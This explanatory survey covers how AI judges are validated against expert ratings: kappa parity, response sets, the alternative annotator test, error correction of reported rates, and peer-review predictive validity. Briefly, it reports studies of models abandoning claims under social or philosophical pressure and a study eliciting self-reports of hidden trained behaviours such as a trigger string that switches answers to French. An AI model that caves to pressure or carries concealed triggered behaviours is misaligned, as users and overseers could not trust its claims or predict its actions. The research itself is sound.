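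### A judge trained on the ratings

In 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used LMCA ratings to train and test a judge. The judge was Qwen 3.6-27B, a freely downloadable model, which gave each critique a single digit from 0 to 9 without reasoning first. The researchers trained it to put most of its probability on digits near the expert's rating, then tested it on critiques it hadn't seen.

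The researchers' error measure compares pairs of critiques of the same argument. If the expert scores two critiques 0.7 and 0.1 and the judge ranks them in the wrong order, the error is the difference, 0.6. If the judge ties them, the error is half the difference, and if it ranks them correctly, the error is zero. The researchers split the data into training and test critiques in five different ways, and the trained judge beat the original model every time. It closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge.

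Most of the gain came from weak critiques. In one of the five test sets, the expert had scored 100 critiques at 0.1 or lower:

| Weak critiques | Number | Original model's average score | Original model scored 0.9 or above | Trained judge scored 0.9 or above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model-written | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Human-written | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The original model seems to overrate fluent, confident prose typical of models. But many of the model-written critiques entered the dataset because earlier AI judges had disagreed about them or rated them highly. AI judges are therefore more likely than usual to overrate the weak ones, and this alone could explain the gap between 29% and 10%.

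A test with rewritten critiques somewhat supports that explanation. Even before training, the model gave the rewritten versions almost the same scores as the originals. This suggests it wasn't responding to particular wording, though it could still have been responding to fluency or confidence, which a rewrite can preserve. The trained judge kept its advantage on the rewritten critiques, so it hadn't simply memorised phrases that go with low ratings.

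The Mandarin results were mixed at first. On translated critiques, the trained judge did worse than the original model in two of the five test sets. The researchers suspected that they had stopped training too early, and they repeated one of the five experiments with twelve passes through the training data instead of three:

| Ranking error | Original model | Three passes | Twelve passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
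| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

After twelve passes the judge was almost as good in Mandarin as in English, even though it had trained on fewer critiques than the three-pass version (262 instead of 343). This was only one test set, but it is good evidence that most of what the judge learned doesn't depend on English wording.

Translation usually preserves some superficial cues, such as a critique's length or its numbered list of objections. If strong critiques in the dataset tend to be long, a judge could learn to reward length and still pass both the paraphrase test and the Mandarin test. Padding the weak critiques and shortening the strong ones would expose this.

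None of these tests can distinguish better judgment from better imitation of the expert. The judge was trained and tested on ratings from the same source, so a personal taste would count as accuracy in both. The researchers hope to train other models to write arguments that such a judge rates highly, which would spread any such taste further. They could check for this with the existing data by training the judge on Cooper's ratings alone and testing it on critiques that Oesterheld, Kastner or Nguyen rated independently. If its errors shrink as much against their ratings as against hers, it has learned something the team shares. Only ratings from outside the team could show whether other experts would recognise it as good judgment.

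## Testing an AI judge against experts who disagree

When experts disagree, no AI judge can agree with all of them, so developers often argue that a judge is good enough if it agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. This *human-parity argument* became popular in 2023, when Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 and people preferred the same chatbot answer more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people did. Researchers now use the argument even when agreement is low.

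### Matching a low level of agreement

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 AI models with replies such as "That's completely false". An AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled whether each model had maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim. The judge's agreement with one expert, measured by kappa, was 0.52 on 320 responses. That expert's agreement with a second expert was 0.54 on 100 of the same responses.

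In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether models gave up a position under philosophical pressure, such as an argument that they have no lasting self whose commitments could bind them. On 30 responses, two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.395 and with the judge at kappas between 0.405 and 0.469. The researchers conclude that the main problem is ambiguity in the labels, not a systematic failure of the judge.

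These figures give the researchers some reason to accept the judge's labels if they would have accepted labels from one more rater like these. The low kappas are also a reason to use coarser labels, whoever assigns them. When Alnasser and colleagues merged their four labels into two, keep the claim or drop it, kappa rose to 0.67 both between the experts and between the judge and the first expert.

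The match in the second study is based on only 30 responses, so the judge could be much better or much worse than a second person. With that sample size, a kappa of 0.395 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.73, and changing one label would move it by about 0.07.

Even an exact match on thousands of responses wouldn't rule out bias. Suppose 50 of 100 responses gave in to pressure and 50 held firm. Two people each mislabel a random 20% of both kinds. The judge also mislabels 20 responses, but all of them are responses that held firm:

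| | Labelled "gave in", of the 50 that did | Labelled "gave in", of the 50 that held firm | Reported rate of giving in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person | 40 | 10 | 50% |
| Judge | 50 | 20 | 70% |

The two people agree with each other on 68 responses on average, and each agrees with the judge on 68. Kappa is 0.36 in both cases, but the judge overstates the rate by 20 percentage points. Adding more people would cancel out their random mistakes, while running the judge again would repeat its mistakes.

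Parity, at 68 responses, is also well below the agreement ceiling, because a judge that made no mistakes would agree with each person on 80.

The items on which the experts agree are more informative. Alnasser and colleagues report that the judge matched the experts' shared label only 44.9% of the time with four labels, compared with 85.2% with the merged labels. The 44.9% is surprisingly low, because the judge agreed with the first expert on 70.9% of the full sample. The experts agreed on 69 of the 100 responses they both rated, so the judge matched about 31 of those. Even if it had sided with the first expert on all 31 disagreements, it would have agreed with that expert on only 62 of the 100. Either these responses were unusually hard for the judge or one of the figures is wrong. If the 44.9% is right, the judge was not behaving like a third expert, despite the matching kappas.

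People and AI judges may also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) argues that shared biases often explain why AI judges agree with each other, and that a shared rubric structure can inflate their agreement.

### When raters accept more than one answer

Sometimes raters disagree only because the form requires them to pick one answer when they would accept several. Guerdan and colleagues call the answer a rater picks a *forced-choice* rating, and all the answers the rater would accept a *response set*.

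Suppose raters label a comment as toxic or not toxic, and 60% choose "toxic". It may be that 60% accept only "toxic" and 40% accept only "not toxic". Or 40% may accept only "toxic", 20% only "not toxic", and the remaining 40% may accept both and flip a coin. The forced choices are the same, but 60% of raters accept "toxic" in the first case and 80% in the second. In general:

share choosing "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + f × share accepting both

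share accepting "toxic" = share accepting only "toxic" + share accepting both

Here f is the chance that a rater who accepts both answers picks "toxic" when forced to choose one. For tasks with more answers, these chances go in a table called the *forced-choice translation matrix*. Multiplying this matrix by the shares of raters with each response set gives the share of raters who pick each answer when forced to choose.

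Guerdan and colleagues prove that working backwards from forced choices to response sets is impossible unless the task is *fully specified*, meaning that every possible response set has its own option on the form. Otherwise, infinitely many mixtures of response sets fit the same forced choices. Adding a third option, "could be either", would fully specify the toxicity task.

When raters are forced to choose, their habits settle the unclear cases. This loses information that the people who use the ratings may need to settle those cases in their own way. A children's website might remove any comment that could reasonably count as toxic, while a political forum might remove only comments that nobody could defend.

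The framework separates how researchers collect ratings from how they summarise them. For the second version of the toxicity example, the summaries would be:

| Ratings collected | Summary of the human ratings | Result | How to compare a judge with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer each | Most common answer | "Toxic" | Share of matches, or kappa |
| One answer each | Share choosing each answer | 60% toxic, 40% not toxic | Distance between the two sets of shares |
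| All acceptable answers | Answers that at least half accept | Both | Whether the judge's answers are among them |
| All acceptable answers | Share accepting each answer | 80% toxic, 60% not toxic | Average squared difference |

#### Two judges that change places

Ten people rate four comments. One comment is plainly toxic, one is plainly harmless, and two are sarcastic and could be friendly or cruel. Each judge gives the same answer every time.

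| | Toxic comment | Harmless comment | Each sarcastic comment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People, forced choice | 10 toxic | 10 not toxic | 2 toxic, 8 not toxic |
| People, response sets | 10 toxic only | 10 not toxic only | 8 both, 2 not toxic only |
| Judge A, forced choice | Toxic | Not toxic | Not toxic |
| Judge A, response set | Toxic only | Not toxic only | Not toxic only |
| Judge B, forced choice | Toxic | Not toxic | Toxic |
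| Judge B, response set | Toxic only | Not toxic only | Both |

On forced choices, judge A matches the majority on all four comments and judge B on only two. A developer would choose A.

Using the response sets reverses the order of the two judges. For each sarcastic comment, 80% of people accept "toxic" and 100% accept "not toxic". Judge A's figures are 0% and 100%, so its squared difference from people's figures is 0.8² = 0.64. Judge B's are 100% and 100%, so its squared difference is 0.2² = 0.04. Averaged over the four comments, the error is 0.32 for A and 0.02 for B.

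A website that removes every comment that at least half of people would accept as toxic should remove three of the four. Judge B would remove the right three, while judge A would leave both sarcastic ones up. The two judges handle the plain cases equally well. Judge B also identifies both readings of the sarcastic comments, but when forced to choose, it chooses differently from most people.

#### How much the standard method loses

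Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 tasks, including detecting toxicity, checking facts and rating summaries. Each judge rated every item ten times in each format. For each agreement measure, the researchers took the judge that scored best and tested it on two practical jobs, deciding which texts to filter out and estimating how many texts have a given property.

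The standard method did worst on toxicity, where forced choices ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh, but Sonnet's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. For the fluency of summaries, one forced-choice measure selected GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and using GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. These are extreme cases, and the standard method picked the best judge on other tasks.

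The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers simulated the human response sets in these experiments. They assumed a chance that someone who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and varied it over the wide range they had measured in the AI judges (0.10 to 0.53 for fluency alone). They also assumed the same chance for every item within a task, although people are surely more likely to accept both answers for a sarcastic comment than for a plain insult.

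The comparison also somewhat favours response sets, because the researchers used them to define success at both jobs. That definition is right if users want to settle unclear cases themselves. If a company only wants to predict which button people will press, forced choices are the right reference.

The theorem doesn't depend on any of this, and the remedy needs little extra data. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for 100 items was enough to estimate the translation matrix and select judges almost as well as with full response sets. Researchers who have only forced choices can still compare how often people and the judge choose each answer, instead of comparing majority answers. The best such measure in the experiments heavily penalises a judge that almost never gives an answer many people give. On average, it did nearly as well as response sets until the assumed chance reached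 0.2 to 0.3.

### Leaving out one expert at a time

The parity argument compares two averages and leaves the reader to decide whether they are close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned it into a test with a yes-or-no result. It needs at least three people who have rated the same items, and works like this for labels:

1. Leave out one person, say Ann, and use the others' labels as the reference.
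2. For each item, find the share of the others who agree with Ann and the share who agree with the judge.
3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as Ann, and how often Ann does at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract a *cost allowance* from Ann's figure, because human labels are more expensive. The judge beats Ann if its figure is significantly higher than what remains of hers.
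5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The *winning rate* is the share of people the judge beats, and the judge passes if it beats at least half.

For scores, step 2 uses the distance from the other people's scores.

Suppose the judge does better than Ann on 15 of 100 items, Ann does better on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge is at least as good on 80% and Ann on 85%. With an allowance of 0.2, Ann's figure drops to 65%. The test statistic is the difference between the original figures minus the allowance, divided by its standard error:

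t = (0.85 − 0.80 − 0.20) / 0.059 = −2.5

That is low enough for the judge to count as beating Ann, even though Ann did better. With an allowance of 0.1, t is −0.8, which is not low enough for the judge to beat her.

Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. With the same labels, Ann would therefore lose to the judge if she were an expert but not if she were a crowd worker. A larger allowance for experts makes sense financially, because experts cost more. But it seems backwards if the project hired experts because mistakes are serious. A medical project could set a smaller allowance or require a higher winning rate.

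#### Which judges passed

The researchers tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed as a judge with at least one type of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that had supplied much of the evidence in 2023 that GPT-4 was on par with people. Each expert had rated only about 82 MT-Bench items, so the test may have been too weak to detect a good judge.

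A judge can pass the test without being accurate. On one dataset, where crowd workers classified how two words are related, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time but beat half of the workers, because pairs of workers agreed only 33% of the time. On MT-Bench, it matched the majority 68% of the time but beat none of the human raters.

Judges could also pass on one part of a task and fail on another. All the judges tested on photographs of skin lesions passed on colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. Bavaresco (2025) found similar inconsistency across more than 70,000 human-rated items, and recommended checking a judge against people on the particular task before using it.

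The test is practical for small projects, since 50 to 100 items are often enough. There are barely enough items to test the judge trained on Cooper's ratings of critiques. At least four experts rated 52 of the critiques, and these could be used if the judge wasn't trained on them.

#### Does the test reward conformity?

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test copies the majority label, or the average if the ratings are scores. This is a serious drawback of the test if the majority has missed something.

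Suppose five philosophers decide whether a critique succeeds. Four say yes, and the fifth says no because she has noticed a paragraph that answers the critique. The test leaves out each philosopher in turn and compares how well that philosopher and the judge agree with the other four. A judge that takes the paragraph into account and answers no does worse than each of the four who said yes and ties with the fifth. A judge that answers yes ties with the four and beats the fifth, so on this item the test rewards the judge for the wrong answer.

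The researchers can reply that the majority is the best reference available without an answer key, but this is weak when raters tend to make the same mistake. The paper also proposes variants that protect minority opinions or give more weight to better annotators, though the weighting requires knowing who the better annotators are.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test for projects in which different people rate different items. It draws at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the judge passes if there is enough evidence that the replacement raises disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if the human labels have an alpha of 0.6, the alpha after replacement must be above 0.56.

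Of 201 combinations of a judge and a dataset, 71 (35%) passed. The pass rate rose to 47% when each judge used its best prompt, though trying five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that people have too little in common for the judge to preserve. The test also rewards conformity, and a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters. The researchers suggest testing each group separately if that matters.

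### Fitting a judge to the average or to one person

Developers can build a separate AI judge for each expert instead of one that imitates the whole panel. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. Technical and business experts scored about 300 AI-generated product ideas, each based on a patent, on qualities such as technical validity and market size. Agreement among the experts, measured by alpha, was often close to zero and sometimes negative.

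The researchers argue that the experts agreed more about which ideas belonged in the top half. They measured this by dividing the number of ideas that both experts put in their top half by the number that at least one of them put there. This measure does not correct for chance, and two halves chosen at random would score about 0.33. An overlap of 0.4 is therefore weak evidence that two experts share a standard.

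The study compared three kinds of judge. One saw only the rubric. An *aggregate judge* also saw up to nine ideas with scores from other experts, and a *personalised judge* saw up to nine with scores from the expert whose ratings it had to predict. The rubric alone was often useless, with agreement near zero for many of the qualities. The table shows how far the other two judges' top halves overlapped with the expert's:

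| Quality | Aggregate judge | Personalised judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Technical validity | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Innovativeness | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Business need | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Market size | 0.57 | 0.65 |

The aggregate judge did better on innovativeness, one of the few qualities the experts agreed on reasonably well, with alphas of 0.33 and 0.46 in two of the three fields. That makes sense, because when experts share a standard, a judge can learn it from any expert's examples.

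Part of the personalised judge's advantage may come from learning how strict an expert is. One expert gave an idea for medical-records software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised judge also gave it 2, while the aggregate judge gave it 4, although the two judges described the idea in similar terms. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because scoring everything lower doesn't change which ideas are in an expert's top half.

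The comparison was somewhat unfair to the aggregate judge, which had to predict one expert's scores without seeing any examples from that expert. Nobody tested how well it predicted the panel's average. The results show that experts have stable preferences that a model can learn from a few examples, but not that a personalised judge gives better ratings. A judge fitted to an expert who undervalues unfamiliar technology will undervalue it too.

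Personalised judges, each fitted to one expert's scores, are most useful for showing how much a rating depends on the rater. For the housing critique, a single judge fitted to the average of the four experts' scores would have a target of 0.42. Personalised judges would have targets from 0.13 to 0.70, and a spread like that in their ratings would show the user that the experts disagree.

### Correcting a reported rate for the judge's errors

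Researchers often care less about individual items than about a total, such as the share of a model's answers that are harmful. They can correct this share if they know how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

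*Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it doesn't flag. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and flags 17% of a model's answers:

(0.17 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 0.10

Only 10% of the answers are harmful. In 1,000 answers, the judge would flag 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 90 of the 900 harmless ones, so more than half of its flags would be false alarms.

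The correction can also change a comparison between models. If the judge flags 24% of a second model's answers, the corrected rate is 20%, so the second model gives harmful answers twice as often as the first. The reported rates of 17% and 24% understate this difference. The correction assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models. A judge that is more lenient toward one model's style will have a lower sensitivity for that model, so the researcher should measure sensitivity separately for each model.

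The corrected rate is also less certain than it looks. If the researcher estimated the specificity from 100 harmless answers, its standard error is 0.03. The first model's corrected rate would be 6% if the specificity were 0.87 and 14% if it were 0.93.

#### When experts dispute the labels

Measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity requires someone to decide which answers are really harmful. Suppose two experts check the same 1,000 answers. The first calls 100 of them harmful, which gives the figures above. The second also counts 60 borderline answers as harmful, 40 of which the judge had flagged. By the second expert's labels, sensitivity is 120/160, or 0.75, and specificity is 790/840, or 0.94. The second model's corrected rate is then 26% instead of 20%. If both experts' standards are defensible, neither rate is a mistake, and the researcher should report both.

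Plain mistakes in the labels can do more damage. Suppose the judge's true sensitivity is 0.80 and its true specificity is 0.90, but the expert mislabels a random 5% of the answers used to check it. If 10% of these answers are harmful, the expert will label 14% as harmful, and about a third of those labels will be wrong. The judge correctly leaves most of these wrongly labelled answers unflagged, but each one counts as a miss. Its measured sensitivity therefore falls to 0.575, while its measured specificity barely changes, at 0.896.

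The researcher then uses these figures for another model, 30% of whose answers are harmful. The judge flags 31% of that model's answers, which is nearly right, but the formula changes the estimate to 44%. So before correcting a judge's rate, it is worth having a second expert recheck the labels, especially those for the rarer kind of answer.

### Checking final labels instead of single decisions

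Some studies combine several AI decisions into one label. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, developed a way to make a model describe a hidden behaviour it had learned in training, such as answering in French whenever a certain string appears. To measure how often the model invented a behaviour, they had one AI judge decide whether each description matched the real behaviour. If it didn't, a second judge classified it as an invention, an ordinary remark about chatbots or another kind of failure.

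In a July 2026 appendix, the researchers had four people and two AI models relabel samples of the final results, without seeing the judges' labels or which method had produced each description. They did this because checking each decision separately would not have shown how reliable the final labels were. If two decisions are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 81% of the time.

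They had deliberately oversampled rare categories, so they weighted the results by each category's share of the full data. For example, suppose the judge puts 60% of failed descriptions in the "invention" category and 40% elsewhere, and the raters see inventions in 80% of the first group and 25% of the second. The corrected share is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.58. This method avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity, but the result applies only to the data the sample came from.

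The table shows the share of all descriptions that were inventions, for the new method and an earlier one:

| Whose labels | Earlier method | New method | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI judges | 0.59 | 0.29 | 2.03 |
| All six raters | 0.59 | 0.35 | 1.67 |
| Two AI raters | 0.60 | 0.37 | 1.62 |
| Three volunteers | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.27 |

The new method did better no matter who supplied the labels. The researchers' claim that it "roughly halves" inventions is true only by the AI judges' labels, while the reduction was about a fifth by the volunteers' labels.

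The ranking of the two methods also reversed for a model that had picked up a tendency towards German nationalism. The AI judges credited the earlier method with 37 descriptions of the general tendency and the new one with 13. Multiplying each count by the share that raters confirmed gives about 4 for the earlier method and 11 for the new one.

The check behind the table was incomplete because the raters examined only descriptions that the first judge had already rejected. In a separate task, raters reviewed descriptions that this judge had accepted, and 23% of their verdicts were that the description didn't report the behaviour at all. Some of those descriptions may be inventions that the corrected figures don't count.

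### Ranking systems of similar quality

A judge can also pass a test that is easier than the job it will do. Developers often use AI judges to decide whether a small change has improved a system, but researchers usually validate those judges by having them rank systems of very different quality (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, *The Progress Illusion*, 2025).

One popular test, AlpacaEval, has a judge compare each system's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Xu and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of systems with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. For a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length, tau was 0.87 over all pairs. It was 0.20 for pairs within two points of each other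 on AlpacaEval, which is about the size of the improvements that papers typically report. Ignoring ties, the two rankings agreed on about 93% of all pairs but only 60% of the close ones.

Other tests showed similar drops. For improvements of a typical size, tau fell from 0.77 to 0.21 on Arena-Hard and from 0.79 to 0.35 on MT-Bench.

Chatbot Arena's ranking is also least certain for systems of similar quality, so even a perfect judge would disagree with it about some close pairs. We therefore can't tell from the low figures how much of the error comes from the judge. But the figures are low enough that a two-point gain on AlpacaEval is poor evidence that people would prefer the new system.

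The choice of reference model adds to the problem. If the reference beats two weak systems on every question, both score zero and the judge can't tell them apart. Xu and colleagues recommend a reference of about the same quality as the systems under test. They also found a related weakness in human votes. Rankings based only on votes against one reference model had a correlation below 0.6 with Chatbot Arena's official ranking, for each of the ten references they tried. The low correlations are probably due partly to using far fewer votes.

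*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that a high correlation between rankings of systems can hide disagreement about individual items, because mistakes that affect all systems equally leave the order unchanged. *JuStRank* (2025) points out that tests on individual items can also miss a judge's bias towards particular systems. For example, if two equally good systems each deserve to win 50 of 100 comparisons, a judge that gets 95 right will still give one system 55 wins if all five mistakes favour it.

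A judge can also become less trustworthy without changing. Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, describes how developers build into their systems the same AI judges that later evaluate them, or similar ones. The systems then drift towards answers that such judges rate highly. An old set of human ratings contains few answers of this kind, so a judge can keep scoring well on it while it overrates answers from new systems. Dietz therefore recommends that people rate fresh answers in every round of evaluation.

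## Later outcomes as a check on ratings

One way to check ratings is to wait and see whether highly rated items turn out better. Unlike collecting new human ratings, this doesn't require another opinion of the item.

A later outcome is a fair check on ratings only if the raters were trying to predict it. A teacher who marks stories for style hasn't failed if her favourites sell badly. The ratings also must not cause the outcome. If a school gives smaller classes to the pupils a teacher rates highly, those pupils may do better in exams because of the classes, even if the teacher rated them at random.

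### Two committees for the same paper

It helps to know first how much a rating depends on luck. The NeurIPS conference measured this in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the second.

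| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same figure if committees accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

In 2014, one committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22 papers were on both lists. The committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with 15% for a paper that the first committee rejected. Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers, and leaving out the mildest disagreements reduces the rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. But the committees agreed very little about which papers were outstanding. In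 2021, one picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, with only three in common.

Kim and colleagues cite these results as a reason not to judge AI reviewers by whether they match human verdicts. The results also imply a limit on how well review scores can predict anything. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014. By the formula for the agreement ceiling, the correlation between one committee's scores and papers' true quality could be no higher than √0.55, or about 0.74.

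### What happened to the 2014 papers

Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the 2014 submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had almost no correlation with citations (0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, where the correlation was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but poor at identifying good ones.

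Part of this contrast is probably due to *range restriction*. If a sample includes only high-scoring items, the scores hardly differ, so they can't explain much of the variation in later outcomes. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, give an example from pilot training. Scores on an entrance test correlated at 0.64 with completing the training, but at only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores.

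We can estimate the same effect for NeurIPS. Suppose scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) follow bell curves, and the conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score. A correlation of 0.29 across all submissions would then become 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers, 0.05, is lower than 0.15, but only by about two standard errors. Reviewers may be worse at judging good papers than bad ones, but the evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the two correlations.

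Studies of research grants have the same problem, because funders rarely pay for low-scoring projects. Of the funded applications that Lindner and Nakamura studied at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, 97% had scores in the best 30%. An earlier analysis of about 130,000 funded NIH grants found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. But when Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, they found that the scores predicted productivity poorly (*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*).

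Whether range restriction matters depends on the decision. A funder choosing among the best 20% of applications needs to know how well scores predict outcomes within that group, and they seem to predict them badly. But this doesn't show that the panels were wrong about the applications they rejected. Funders also often negotiate changes after the review, so the project that researchers carry out may differ somewhat from the one the panel scored.

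### When a good score brings its own reward

Combining accepted and rejected papers would avoid range restriction, but acceptance itself probably attracts citations, which is why Cortes and Lawrence kept the two groups apart. Suppose every paper would get 35 citations if accepted and 20 if rejected, and reviewers give scores at random. The accepted papers would still get 75% more citations, so the reviewers would look like good judges.

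*The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compared papers with similar content and found that those at general machine-learning venues had about 75% more citations than those at specialist language-processing venues. Some of that gap may come from quality, since two papers with similar content needn't be equally good.

*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) explains that separating the effect of acceptance from that of quality would require a conference to accept some papers at random. The NeurIPS experiments came close to this by accident, because the organisers chose the duplicated papers at random and accepted nearly all of those that either committee recommended. This let in 92 extra papers in 2021. Because the extra papers were only a tenth of the duplicated papers, even if acceptance gave them 75% more citations, the average for all the duplicated papers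 would rise by only about 8%, which would be hard to detect.

Another option is to study only rejected papers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) covers 10,625 submissions that ICLR, another machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. The rejected papers with the highest average scores, enough to increase each year's acceptances by 10%, later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random choice would have. Review scores therefore carry some information about later citations, even among papers that got no help from ICLR. However, other conferences may have accepted the better-scoring papers sooner and given them a similar boost.

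Wang also tested whether a lone enthusiast tends to be right. Papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did, given their average score, had about as many citations as randomly chosen papers. This is a reason not to trust one high score over the panel's average. The analysis used only scores, so it doesn't show that a lone rater with a good argument is usually wrong. It also doesn't rule out that lone enthusiasts spot a few great successes. In addition, no citation record could be found for about 30% of the rejected papers.

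#### Comparing human and AI reviewers

Ratings that influence outcomes can also distort comparisons between human and AI judges. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) tested five ways of scoring ICLR 2025 submissions with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The best method gave the model five papers at a time.

| Correlation with citations | Human reviewers | Best AI method |
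| --- | --- | --- |
| All 126 papers | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Accepted papers | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Rejected papers | 0.41 | 0.42 |

The human scores helped decide which papers ICLR accepted, and the AI scores didn't. Any citations that papers gained from being accepted therefore made only the human reviewers look better. This effect matters much less when accepted and rejected papers are analyzed separately, and the human advantage is then smaller or absent. These separate results are rough, since they cover only 74 accepted and 34 rejected papers.

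All these correlations are probably higher than they would be for ordinary submissions, because Huang and Zhou deliberately included many papers with very high and very low scores (the reverse of range restriction). *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) reports correlations with later citations of only 0.14 for human scores and 0.21 for gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model.

#### Popularity and quality

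Even if acceptance had no effect on citations, they would be an imperfect measure of quality. Lindner and Nakamura argue that researchers often cite papers to persuade readers, and that striking results attract more citations than equally relevant results that are small or uncertain. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong.

Suppose quality explains 20% of the variation in citations, and how fashionable the topic is, which is unrelated to quality, explains 40%. If a referee judged quality perfectly, their scores would have a correlation of √0.2, or about 0.45, with citations. A referee who scored only how fashionable the topic was would reach √0.4, or about 0.63, and would look like the better referee.

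At NeurIPS 2014, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that clear papers are both easier to judge and easier to cite. If so, citation counts partly reflect how well a paper is written.

### Carrying out ideas that experts had rated

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated, instead of relying on citations. The ideas were for research on language models. People had written 19, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24. Each of 43 researchers chose some topics and received a random idea from those topics, without knowing whether a person or the system had written it. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on their ideas and wrote short papers. Other experts,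 who also didn't know the source, then rated the papers from 1 to 10.

Because the researchers didn't choose the ideas, low-rated ones had the same chance as high-rated ones, which avoids range restriction.

| Average rating | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
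| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended with lower scores, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones, but it does not show that the AI ideas were worse.

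The experts' comments suggest this happened because they often assumed a method would work when they had only the idea, then noticed missing comparisons, high costs and small improvements once they had results. One AI idea had impressed them partly because it included a planned study with native speakers of several languages, which the researcher replaced with an AI judge. Researchers similarly replaced planned human evaluations in five other AI ideas, but in none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six AI ideas didn't change the conclusions.

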